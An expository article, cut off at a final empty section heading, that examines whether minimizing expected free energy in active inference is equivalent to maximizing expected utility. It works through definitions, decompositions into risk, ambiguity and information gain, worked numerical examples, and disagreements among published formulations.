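# Does minimizing expected free energy amount to maximizing expected utility?

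## What are expected free energy and expected utility, and what would make them the same?

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have developed since the late 2000s. It treats all three as inference under a probabilistic model of the world. An active inference agent's preferences are a probability distribution over what it expects to observe, not a separate reward signal. The agent scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy, where lower is better. Expected utility theory is an older and much more widely used account of choice under uncertainty. In it, an agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Proponents of active inference hold that maximizing expected utility is a special case of minimizing expected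 free energy.

### States, observations and actions

A commuter reaches a bus stop a few minutes late. The state is whether the bus has already gone. The commuter cannot see the state directly but can see whether other people are waiting, which is an observation. The available actions are to wait, walk, or look the bus up on a phone.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent always sees the state. With a live display of the bus's position, the commuter would face an MDP. Without the display, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the commuter has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and revise it as evidence comes in. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) illustrate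 the difference with a game where an agent must name a colour, and the right answer depends on the colours of three balls. The agent sees only one ball at a time, so it has to decide where to look as well as what to answer. If it saw all three at once, it would face an MDP.

Looking at a ball, like checking the phone, changes the agent's belief and little else. The two theories are most likely to differ on actions of this kind.

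A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "check the phone, then walk". A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or belief, such as "check the phone, and walk if the bus has gone". Papers on active inference often call a plan a policy.

### Entropy, divergence and variational free energy

Suppose the commuter starts with probability 0.8 that the bus is still to come and 0.2 that it has gone. The entropy of a distribution measures how unsure it leaves the agent:

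$$H[P] = -\sum_s P(s)\ln P(s)$$

The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprise. The commuter's belief has an entropy of 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Even odds would give 0.69, and certainty would give zero.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D[Q\,\|\,P] = \sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

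The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The commuter starts with a probability of 0.2 that the bus has gone. An empty stop has probability 0.6 if the bus has gone and 0.1 if it is still to come, so when the commuter finds the stop empty, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the bus has gone to 0.6. The divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.38 nats. In the other order it is 0.33 nats, so divergence, unlike distance, depends on the order.

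Variational free energy combines a belief $Q$, an observation $o$ and the agent's model $P$:

$$F[Q] = \sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)} = D[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)] - \ln P(o)$$

The last term is the surprise of the observation. Because the divergence cannot be negative, $F$ is an upper bound on that surprise. Under the commuter's model, an empty stop has probability 0.2 and therefore a surprise of 1.61 nats. A commuter who ignored the empty stop and kept the old belief would have a free energy of 1.94 nats. The extra 0.33 nats is the divergence of the old belief from the correct one, and moving to the correct belief removes it.

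Minimizing $F$ over all possible beliefs is therefore just Bayesian inference, as Gershman (2019) points out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* Minimizing $F$ is useful in practice when a problem has too many states to compute the sum that Bayes' rule requires. The agent then searches a restricted family of beliefs, which usually gives an approximation to the exact posterior.

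### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

If $u(o)$ is the utility of an outcome, the expected utility of a plan $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o P(o\mid\pi)\,u(o)$$

Why should an agent care about this average and not, say, the worst case? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1947. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It rests on four axioms:

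- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

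If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximizes the expectation of a fixed utility function has preferences that satisfy the axioms.

The proof shows how to construct the utility function. For the commuter, we can set the utility of being stranded to 0 and the utility of catching the bus to 1. We then find the gamble between those two outcomes that the commuter considers exactly as good as walking. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of catching the bus, walking has a utility of 0.6. Before the commuter sees the stop, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8, so the commuter should wait. Seeing that the stop is empty lowers this to 0.4, so the commuter should walk.

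The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the function as unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that one may multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant. Utilities of 10, 16 and 20 would therefore produce the same choices as 0, 0.6 and 1. The theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are or why the agent values them, but it does require the value of a lottery to be linear in the probabilities.

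### From present to expected free energy

In its early form, active inference had no score for future actions. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, described agents that adjust their internal states and their sampling of the environment to minimize free energy. They used this approach to solve the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to back away from a hill before it can climb it, without invoking reward, value or utility. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, then tried to connect this approach with reward maximization, and concluded that optimal policies correspond to prior expectations about the trajectories of hidden states.

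However, variational free energy needs an observation, and a commuter deciding whether to check the phone has not yet seen the screen. In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy, which averages over the observations that a plan is likely to bring. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces expected free energy to that work and describes information gain as an intrinsic objective of the theory. *Deep temporal models and active inference* explains the move to expected free energy on the grounds that beliefs cannot change outcomes, so only action can reduce future surprise. The modeller therefore gives the agent a prior belief that its own plans will minimize expected free energy, though at this stage that belief is an assumption.

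Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, define the score for each future time $\tau$. Summed over the length of the plan, it reads

$$G(\pi) = \sum_\tau \mathbb{E}_{Q(o_\tau,s_\tau\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s_\tau\mid\pi) - \ln P_C(o_\tau,s_\tau)\big]$$

To compute it, the agent projects its current belief forward under the plan, which gives a probability for each possible pair of future state and observation. It evaluates the bracket for each pair, multiplies the result by the pair's probability, and adds up the products.

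The bracket looks like the one in variational free energy, except that the observation is now a prediction and the distribution in the second term now represents the agent's preferences, with high probability for what it wants. The subscript $C$ marks this second change, although most papers write a plain $P$. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an exposition by the theory's proponents, calls the two free energies fundamentally different kinds of functional despite the resemblance. Published definitions of $G$ also differ. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four and finds that they fall into two pairs, one of which can give a higher value than the other.

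*Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. The rat could follow plans such as "go right, then go right" or plans that began with a pause to recall earlier trials. The program computed minus $G$ for each plan, picked one with a probability that rose with this value, carried out the first action, and repeated the process with the updated belief. The rat paused in early trials but stopped pausing once it knew where the reward was.

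### The claim that expected utility is a special case

Proponents have described the relation to expected utility in much the same words for years. They split $G$ into a term that favours plans leading to preferred observations and a term that favours plans from which the agent will learn, then remove the second. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a synthesis of the theory, calls what remains "extrinsic value or expected utility in economics" and says that reinforcement learning and behavioural psychology rest on it. The 2022 exposition says the same of reinforcement learning, game theory and optimal control, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) has almost the same sentence. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses $G$ to design experiments, reads the preference term as an expected utility whose reward function is the logarithm of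 the preference distribution.

Sajid and colleagues give the algebra, in two versions. If the expected information gain is zero, minus $G$ reduces to the expected log preference over observations. Alternatively, one can remove the uncertainty about observations given the state, together with the entropy of the predicted states, and be left with the expected log preference over states. (Their equation asks only that these two quantities cancel.)

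"Removing" a term can mean deleting it from the score, or finding problems in which it is zero or the same for every plan. Deleting it produces a different agent and shows very little, because any sum can be reduced to one of its parts by deleting the others. Finding such problems leaves the agent unchanged and lets us predict when an active inference agent will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Sajid and colleagues write their condition as an equation that a problem might satisfy, but they also simulate separate agents with terms deleted. They say that maximizing expected value is optimal only when the condition holds, but this assumes that $G$ measures what is optimal, which is the point in dispute.

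Gershman argues that if the theorist is free to choose the preference distribution to match the utilities, planning as inference can be a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory, the branch of statistics that maximizes expected utility under uncertain beliefs. On this view, active inference may be equivalent to expected utility maximization, rather than a broader theory that contains it, as others claim.

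### Three senses of "amounts to"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "amounts to", which can mean that the two objectives are the same formula, that they lead to the same choices in every problem, or that they lead to the same choices in some limit or class of problems. The answer is no for the first two meanings and yes, with conditions, for the third.

For the formulas to be the same, $-G$ would have to equal the expectation of one fixed utility function of outcomes, up to scale and a constant. Information gain prevents this because it depends on the agent's prior beliefs as well as the observation. Friston and colleagues emphasize this in their 2025 paper, arguing that no value function of states can reproduce information-seeking. Gershman avoids the problem by counting the information gained from an observation as its utility, which makes information-seeking a case of Bayesian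 decision theory. But this utility changes with the agent's beliefs, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern assign each outcome a fixed number.

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that minimizing $G$ over policies is a convex MDP. In an ordinary MDP, expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state. A convex MDP replaces that linear function with a convex one. Linear functions are also convex, so expected reward and $G$ belong to the same family, but they are not identical.

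Different formulas can still rank every plan the same way, as the two utility scales for the commuter do, so whether they agree in all problems is a separate question. A single counterexample would show that they don't, and the three-ball game nearly provides one. In the trial that Friston and colleagues report, the agent looked at the centre ball, which was red, meaning that the left ball held the answer. It looked left, saw red, and began to choose red. It then looked at the ball on the right, whose colour could no longer affect anything. Looking carried no penalty, so an expected utility maximizer would have been indifferent. Now suppose that each look lowers log preference by half a nat. If the ball's three colours are equally likely, seeing it yields $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats, of information. In a single-step comparison, minimizing $G$ still means looking, while maximizing expected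 utility means not looking.

Agreement is easier to find in a class of problems or in a limit. If every plan has the same expected information gain, $G$ and the expected log preference differ only by a constant and a change of sign, so minimizing $G$ and maximizing the expected log preference select the same plan. The limit involves sharpening the preferences. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) makes the preference distribution $C$ proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Raising $\beta$ magnifies the effect of reward differences between plans, while the information available in a finite problem is bounded. In a one-step choice, minimizing $G$ therefore selects the reward-maximizing action when $\beta$ is large enough.

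Full observability alone does not make the two objectives the same. In an MDP, the agent still learns something when it sees where an uncertain action has led, and that information also lowers $G$. Over several steps, the comparison also depends on whether the agents choose among plans or among policies, because only a policy lets a later action depend on what an earlier one revealed.

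## What does expected free energy measure?

The definition of $G$ uses a joint preference distribution over states and observations, but modellers usually specify preferences over observations alone. The version of expected free energy they get depends on how they extend those preferences to a joint distribution. The most common choice splits expected free energy into the preference and learning terms that Friston, Rigoli and colleagues set out in *Active inference and epistemic value*.

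### Pragmatic and epistemic value

For a single future time, and without the time subscript, the definition reads

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln P_C(o,s)\big]$$

The average runs over the agent's predictions, which combine its forecast of the state, $Q(s\mid\pi)$, with the likelihood $P(o\mid s)$, the probability of each observation in each state. Let $C(o)$ be the preference distribution over observations. The usual next step is to set

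$$P_C(o,s) = C(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$$

where $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing $o$. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, describes this substitution as a convention, not a consequence of the theory. It gives

$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln C(o)\big]\\ &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln C(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]\end{aligned}$$

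The expected log preference is the pragmatic value. The expected divergence of the later belief from the earlier one is the epistemic value, or expected information gain. Both have a minus sign in $G$, so $G$ is low when their sum is high.

The algebra is exact if $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is the true Bayesian posterior. Many agents can compute only an approximation, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) states the assumption that the two are equal. Without this assumption, $G$ gains a further positive term, the expected divergence of the approximate posterior from the true one. Mixing beliefs from different distributions can cause a more serious problem. A true expected divergence cannot be negative, but *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) gives a case in which the quantity labelled epistemic value is strongly negative, so maximizing it no longer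 promotes exploration.

Bayes' rule gives the epistemic term a more familiar form. Since $Q(s\mid o,\pi)/Q(s\mid\pi)$ equals $Q(o,s\mid\pi)$ divided by $Q(o\mid\pi)\,Q(s\mid\pi)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s\mid o,\pi)}{Q(s\mid\pi)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}{Q(o\mid\pi)\,Q(s\mid\pi)}\right] = I(s;o)$$

This is the mutual information between state and observation: the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* points out that it also vanishes once new observations stop changing the agent's beliefs. So

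$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - I(s;o)$$

### Risk and ambiguity

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also measure it as the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the state:

$$I(s;o) = H[Q(o\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

Putting this into the last expression for $G$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi) &= -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - H[Q(o\mid\pi)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]\\ &= D[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]\end{aligned}$$

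Risk is the divergence of predicted from preferred observations, and ambiguity is the expected entropy of the likelihood. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, get both decompositions by regrouping the three-term expression, which needs no new approximation. Grouping the entropy of the observations with the ambiguity gives epistemic value, while grouping it with the log preferences gives risk.

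Risk therefore equals negative pragmatic value minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. It reaches zero when the predicted distribution matches the preferred one, not when the best outcome is certain. If ambiguity is deleted from $G$, the agent tries to match the preferred distribution rather than maximize expected log preference.

Plans with several steps usually need one more approximation. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) first defines $G$ for the whole sequence of future states and observations. It then introduces the mean-field approximation common in practice, which treats beliefs about future states as independent across time steps and does the same for preferences over future observations. This makes $G$ a sum over time steps.

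The sum can count the same information more than once. Suppose an agent takes two readings, each 90% accurate, of an unchanging state with two equally likely values. Together the readings provide 0.514 nats of information, but the sum counts 0.736 nats, which is more than the agent's initial uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

The effect appears in van Oostrum and colleagues' worked example, a T-shaped maze in which a cue reveals which arm holds the reward. At the start, the most probable plan is to choose the cue location for both moves, with probability 0.091. Going to the cue and then into a given arm has probability 0.083. The second visit to the cue is counted as providing another full $\ln 2$ nats of information, although the first would already have revealed the reward's location. This does little harm here because the agent carries out only the first move and then replans. Once it has seen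 the cue, its information term is zero and the correct arm becomes the most probable choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine is in one of two equally likely hidden states, and an agent will see either a green light or a red one. The agent prefers green, with $C = (0.7, 0.3)$. If it looks at the machine's indicator, it sees a light that is meant to be green in one state and red in the other, and is correct 90% of the time. If it stays where it is, it sees an unrelated light that is green 60% of the time.

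If the agent looks, green and red are equally likely, so the expected log preference is $0.5\ln 0.7 + 0.5\ln 0.3 = -0.780$. The light's entropy is 0.693 nats and would be 0.325 nats if the agent knew the state, so looking yields 0.368 nats of information. Staying has an expected log preference of $0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3 = -0.696$ and yields no information.

| Quantity, in nats | Look | Stay |
|---|---|---|
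| Pragmatic value | −0.780 | −0.696 |
| Epistemic value | 0.368 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| $G$ | 0.412 | 0.696 |

Staying has the higher expected log preference by 0.085 nats, so an agent that maximizes only that quantity stays, while one that minimizes $G$ looks because the expected information gain is larger than 0.085 nats. Looking would be worth less if the indicator were less accurate, and the two actions would have equal $G$ at an accuracy of just over 70%.

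The example ends after one observation, so the agent never gets to use what it has learned. In a larger problem, it might later be able to use what it learned about the machine's state, and then an expected utility maximizer might also have reason to look. $G$ assigns looking the same 0.368 nats in both cases.

### Which kinds of uncertainty earn a bonus

The light is almost as unpredictable when the agent stays (an entropy of 0.673 nats) as when it looks (0.693 nats). But the light it sees when it stays is unrelated to the machine, so knowing the machine's state would not help the agent predict it. All of that light's entropy is therefore ambiguity, and subtracting the ambiguity leaves no information gain.

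*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the noisy-TV problem as a classic failure of artificial curiosity. An agent rewarded for novelty or prediction error may keep watching a television that shows static, because static is always new and unpredictable. An active inference agent avoids one version of this problem. If its model treats the static as sensor noise, watching it has no epistemic value.

Suppose instead that the randomness is in the state. Staying flips a weighted switch, and the light shows the switch's position without error. Green still has probability 0.6, and the expected log preference is still −0.696. But because the switch's position is part of the state, the ambiguity is zero and the light carries 0.673 nats of information about the position. $G$ falls from 0.696 to 0.023, so the agent stays.

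The agent expects the same lights with the same probabilities in both cases, so any utility function of the light alone gives both the same expected utility. $G$ differs between them because it depends on where the model places the randomness. This dependence can bring back the noisy-TV problem. If the agent has a remote control that switches a TV to one of ten equally likely channels, and its model counts the channel as a state, every press yields an expected information gain of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, even if the channel is useless.

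When the agent sees the state perfectly, ambiguity is zero and $G$ equals the risk. A switch that always gives green then has a $G$ of $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.357. A switch that gives green 70% of the time matches the preference distribution exactly and has a $G$ of zero, so the agent would choose it over the switch that always gives green, despite the 30% chance of red.

The same distinction between states and sensors applies to continuous quantities. In a linear-Gaussian model, the next state and the observation are linear functions of the current state with normally distributed noise. Information gain depends on the spread of the agent's beliefs and on the sensor noise. If actions only shift the expected state, they change neither, so every plan yields the same information gain and the term does not affect how plans are ranked.

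Corva makes the information term differ between actions again by letting the sensor noise depend on position. In the example, the predicted position has a variance of 2, and the sensor's noise variance is $1 + x^2$ at position $x$. Staying at zero yields $\tfrac12\ln 3$, or 0.55 nats, of information, while moving to position 2 yields $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac75$, or 0.17 nats. This difference need not determine the agent's choice. In a continuous version of the T-maze, the information term favoured moving towards a cue off the preferred path by 1.72 nats, but the preference term favoured the other direction by 4.49 nats, so the agent's first action led away from the cue.

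An agent can still learn from noise if it does not know the noise's statistics. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* distinguishes salience, which is information about hidden states, from novelty, which is information about the model's parameters. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) writes $G$ as risk over states plus ambiguity, minus novelty. Under this definition, an agent that did not know how often the unrelated light was green would gain something from watching the light until it had learned the proportion.

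### Preferences over states or over observations

Risk over observations compares the lights the agent expects with those it prefers, while risk over states compares the states it expects with those it prefers, $D[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(s)]$. Papers use both and often call both $G$.

In the state version, the modeller instead defines the preference distribution as $P_C(o,s) = P(o\mid s)\,C(s)$. The agent prefers particular states and accepts whatever observations they produce. Substituting this distribution into the definition of $G$ gives risk over states plus the same ambiguity term as before.

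To find the gap between the versions, take the divergence between the full predicted and preferred distributions, $D[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P_C(o,s)]$, and split it in two ways. If we split off the state first, the remaining part compares two identical likelihoods and is zero, so the whole divergence is the risk over states. If we split off the observation first, we get

$$\underbrace{D[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(s)]}_{\text{risk over states}} = \underbrace{D[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)]}_{\text{risk over observations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,P_C(s\mid o)]\big]}_{\text{gap}}$$

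Here $C(o)$ is the distribution over observations that the preferred states would produce. The gap measures how far the agent's beliefs after an observation would be from those it would hold after the same observation if it had started from its preferences instead of its forecast. The gap is never negative, so the state version of $G$ is always at least as large as the other version.

For the 90% accurate indicator, preferences of (0.75, 0.25) over the machine's states produce exactly the preferences of (0.7, 0.3) over lights. The risk of looking is 0.144 nats over states and 0.087 over observations, a gap of 0.057. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* treats this gap as approximately zero when it moves from one version to the other, but here the gap is about two fifths of the risk over states.

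Millidge and colleagues call the versions mathematically equivalent, though they acknowledge that the versions may lead to different behaviour. Their derivation uses the agent's own posterior where it should use the preference model's, so it assumes there is no difference between the versions.

The gap can change the agent's choice. With the same indicator and preferences, one plan might put the machine in its preferred state for certain, while another does so with a probability of only 0.4. Ambiguity is 0.325 for both plans. Risk over observations is 0.116 for the certain plan and 0.168 for the uncertain one, so an agent minimizing the observation version chooses the certain plan. Risk over states is 0.288 for the certain plan and 0.274 for the uncertain one, so an agent minimizing the state version chooses the uncertain plan. Expected log preference is higher for the certain plan, whether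 computed over states or over lights.

The reversal occurs because the preference distribution gives the less preferred state a probability of 0.25, so a plan that rules out that state departs from the distribution. An imperfect indicator hides part of this departure, since a machine that is certain to be in the preferred state still shows red 10% of the time.

### Can one definition yield every formulation?

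Théophile Champion and colleagues examined these discrepancies in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, which appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2026. They tried to derive four published formulations from a single definition:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- minus information gain, minus pragmatic value
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- minus the entropy of the predicted states, minus the expected log preference over states and observations jointly (the "entropy and expected energy" form)

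Their main precaution was to keep two distributions apart. A forecast distribution contains the agent's predictions and corresponds to $Q$ above. A target distribution contains its preferences and corresponds to $P_C$. Some earlier derivations had combined factors from different distributions in one application of Bayes' rule, which is valid only within a single distribution. The authors then assumed that forecast and target share the same likelihood, and obtained

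$$\text{observation risk} + \text{ambiguity} = -\text{information gain} - \text{pragmatic value}$$
$$\le\; \text{state risk} + \text{ambiguity} = -\text{entropy} - \text{expected log joint preference}$$

Champion and colleagues count all four as recoverable if the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity. They argue that minimizing an upper bound also minimizes the quantity below it. This does not hold as a rule for choosing between plans. In the machine example, the 40% chance has the smaller upper bound even though certainty has the lower $G$.

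The choice of definition matters because the two pairs are not equally well justified. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's 2022 textbook on active inference derives risk over states plus ambiguity from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* finds no comparable justification for risk over observations plus ambiguity. But only the observation version equals the negative of the sum of pragmatic value and information gain. In the state version, the same expansion leaves the gap as an extra term to be minimized. The derivation for states therefore does not carry over unchanged to the formula that has expected utility as one of its two terms.

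The assumption of a shared likelihood also restricts which preferences the agent can have. If the columns of a matrix $A$ list the probabilities of the observations in each state, preferences over states and observations must satisfy

$$C_o = A\,C_s$$

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* gives an example with a 60% accurate sensor and a preference of 0.8 for the first observation:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_o = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_s = A^{-1}C_o = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ -1\end{pmatrix}$$

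A probability cannot be 2 or −1, and rescaling does not help, because $A$ is invertible and so no other $C_s$ satisfies the equation. Even if the machine were always in the first state, this sensor would produce the first observation only 60% of the time, so no distribution over states can produce it 80% of the time. The compatible preferences are mixtures of the columns of $A$, so here they must give the first observation a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

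A more accurate sensor allows a wider range of preferences for green. The 90% accurate indicator allows any preference between 0.1 and 0.9, including the 0.7 in the example. The unrelated light allows only 0.6, because it is green 60% of the time whatever state the machine is in.

The restriction applies only when a model needs preferences over both states and observations. Champion and colleagues acknowledge that a program can plan without contradiction if it uses only one kind of preference and the matching formula. They lean towards preferences over states, where any preference is valid, but note that these are hard to specify when a neural network learns its own states and nobody knows what each one means. They also tested only two definitions, so another choice of forecast and target might still unite all four formulas.

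One way to try to close the gap is to assume that the agent and the preference model have the same posterior as well as the same likelihood. An appendix to the paper shows that the agent's prior belief about states must then equal its preferences, so the agent already expects exactly what it wants. The proof divides by the likelihood and therefore requires every observation to be possible in every state.

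All four formulations agree when each observation identifies the state, as in an MDP. Friston and colleagues consider systems with negligible random fluctuations, which is essentially this case. The ambiguity term is then zero, and they describe it as redundant for such systems, but they keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous states.

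## Are preferences written as prior beliefs a utility function?

In the machine example, the agent had a preference of 0.7 for green. Most modellers get such numbers by assigning a reward to each outcome and converting the rewards into probabilities.

### From rewards to probabilities and back

If $R(o)$ is the reward for outcome $o$, the usual formula is

$$C(o) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(o))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{o'}\exp(\beta R(o'))$$

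Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the inverse temperature $\beta$ is zero, all outcomes are equally probable, and raising it shifts probability towards the more rewarding ones. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses this formula to turn objective returns into prior beliefs, so that the agent believes its actions will lead to good outcomes.

Taking logarithms reverses the translation:

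$$\ln C(o) = \beta R(o) - \ln Z$$

Any preference distribution $C$ that gives every outcome a positive probability therefore defines a utility function, $\ln C$. In the machine example, green has a utility of −0.357 and red has −1.204, a difference of 0.847.

Suppose an agent scores plans by expected log preference and nothing else. Because the predicted probabilities add up to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln C(o)] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[R(o)] - \ln Z$$

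Because $Z$ is the same for every plan and $\beta$ is positive, the plan with the highest expected log preference also has the highest expected reward, so this agent exactly maximizes expected utility.

If log preference is the utility, minimizing the cross-entropy between the predicted and preferred outcome distributions maximizes expected utility, because that cross-entropy is the negative of expected log preference. Risk is the same cross-entropy minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so minimizing risk also favours plans whose outcomes are hard to predict, and is therefore not expected utility maximization.

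Adding rewards over time corresponds to multiplying preference distributions, since $\exp(\beta(R_1+R_2)) = \exp(\beta R_1)\exp(\beta R_2)$. So giving each time step its own independent preference distribution limits the agent to utilities that are sums over time steps. An agent that wants a left shoe today and a right shoe tomorrow, but has no use for either alone, needs a joint distribution over both days' outcomes.

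The $R$ in the formula also has to be utility, which may differ from money or any other physical measure of reward. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) describes a paraglider who can attempt a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40% chance. Failure is worth zero. The expected height is 0.6 kilometres either way, so Kuhn's active inference agent is indifferent, while a risk-averse expected utility maximizer chooses the lower mountain. Kuhn presents this as a challenge to the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory. But the indifference comes from making log preference proportional to height. If log preference is proportional to the square root of height, the lower mountain scores 0.6 and the higher one 0.49. Both climbs are equally unpredictable, so the active inference agent then chooses the lower mountain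 too.

### Rescaling the preferences

Adding a constant to every reward leaves $C$ unchanged, because $Z$ absorbs it. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer, but it changes $C$, and with it the weight of preferences against information:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(o)] - I(s;o) + \ln Z$$

To see the effect, let the rewards in the machine example be $\ln 0.7$ for green and $\ln 0.3$ for red, so that $\beta = 1$ gives the original preferences. Staying raises the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.6, which is worth $0.1 \times 0.847\beta$ nats. Looking yields 0.368 nats of information whatever the value of $\beta$. The two are equal at

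$$\beta = \frac{0.368}{0.0847} \approx 4.34$$

| $\beta$ | $C(\text{green})$ | Preference advantage of staying, in nats | Information from looking, in nats | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.085 | 0.368 | Look |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.169 | 0.368 | Look |
| 4.34 | 0.975 | 0.368 | 0.368 | Indifferent |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.508 | 0.368 | Stay |

An agent that maximizes expected reward stays in every row. By its standards, the four rows describe the same preferences in different units.

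Dividing $G$ by $\beta$ expresses information in units of reward, with one nat worth $1/\beta$. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, describe $\beta$ as an exchange rate and note that the core theory leaves it unspecified. If a modeller switches the rewards from pounds to pence and forgets to divide $\beta$ by 100, money counts for 100 times as much relative to information. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) divides payoffs ranging from 5 to 12.5 by a temperature, which is $1/\beta$. The preference distribution makes the best payoff about 1,800 times as probable as the worst at a temperature of 1, but only 4.5 times as probable at a temperature of 5.

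Kandemir and Çelikok also show that a constant exchange rate can work badly for an agent that is still learning how its actions affect the world. After $N$ tries of an action, the information gained from another try shrinks roughly as $1/N$, but the error in the action's estimated value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus therefore runs out while the estimate may still be badly wrong. For any fixed rate, they construct a problem in which an agent that adds this bonus to its reward estimates has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action. They instead use the square root of the information gain, which amounts to an exchange rate that grows with experience.

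Could anything outside the theory fix $\beta$? Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, describe a setting in which it has a definite source. An agent with limited capacity for deliberation starts with a prior $p_0$ over its options and pays for moving away from it. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}D[p\,\|\,p_0], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \propto p_0\exp(\beta U)$$

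Here the limit on deliberation determines $\beta$. Variational free energy measures how far a distribution is from a reference function and involves no such limit. Gottwald and Braun point out that one can always write a reference function as the exponential of some quantity times a multiplier, but that this does not explain why the quantity or the multiplier should exist.

The formula also shows that a probability can combine a utility with a prior. A preference of 0.7 for green could come from an even prior and a utility gap of 0.847, or from a prior of 0.7 and no utility gap. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) makes the related criticism that active inference combines utilities and priors into one fixed "desired prior", so a modeller cannot optimize them separately.

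### The LessWrong exchange

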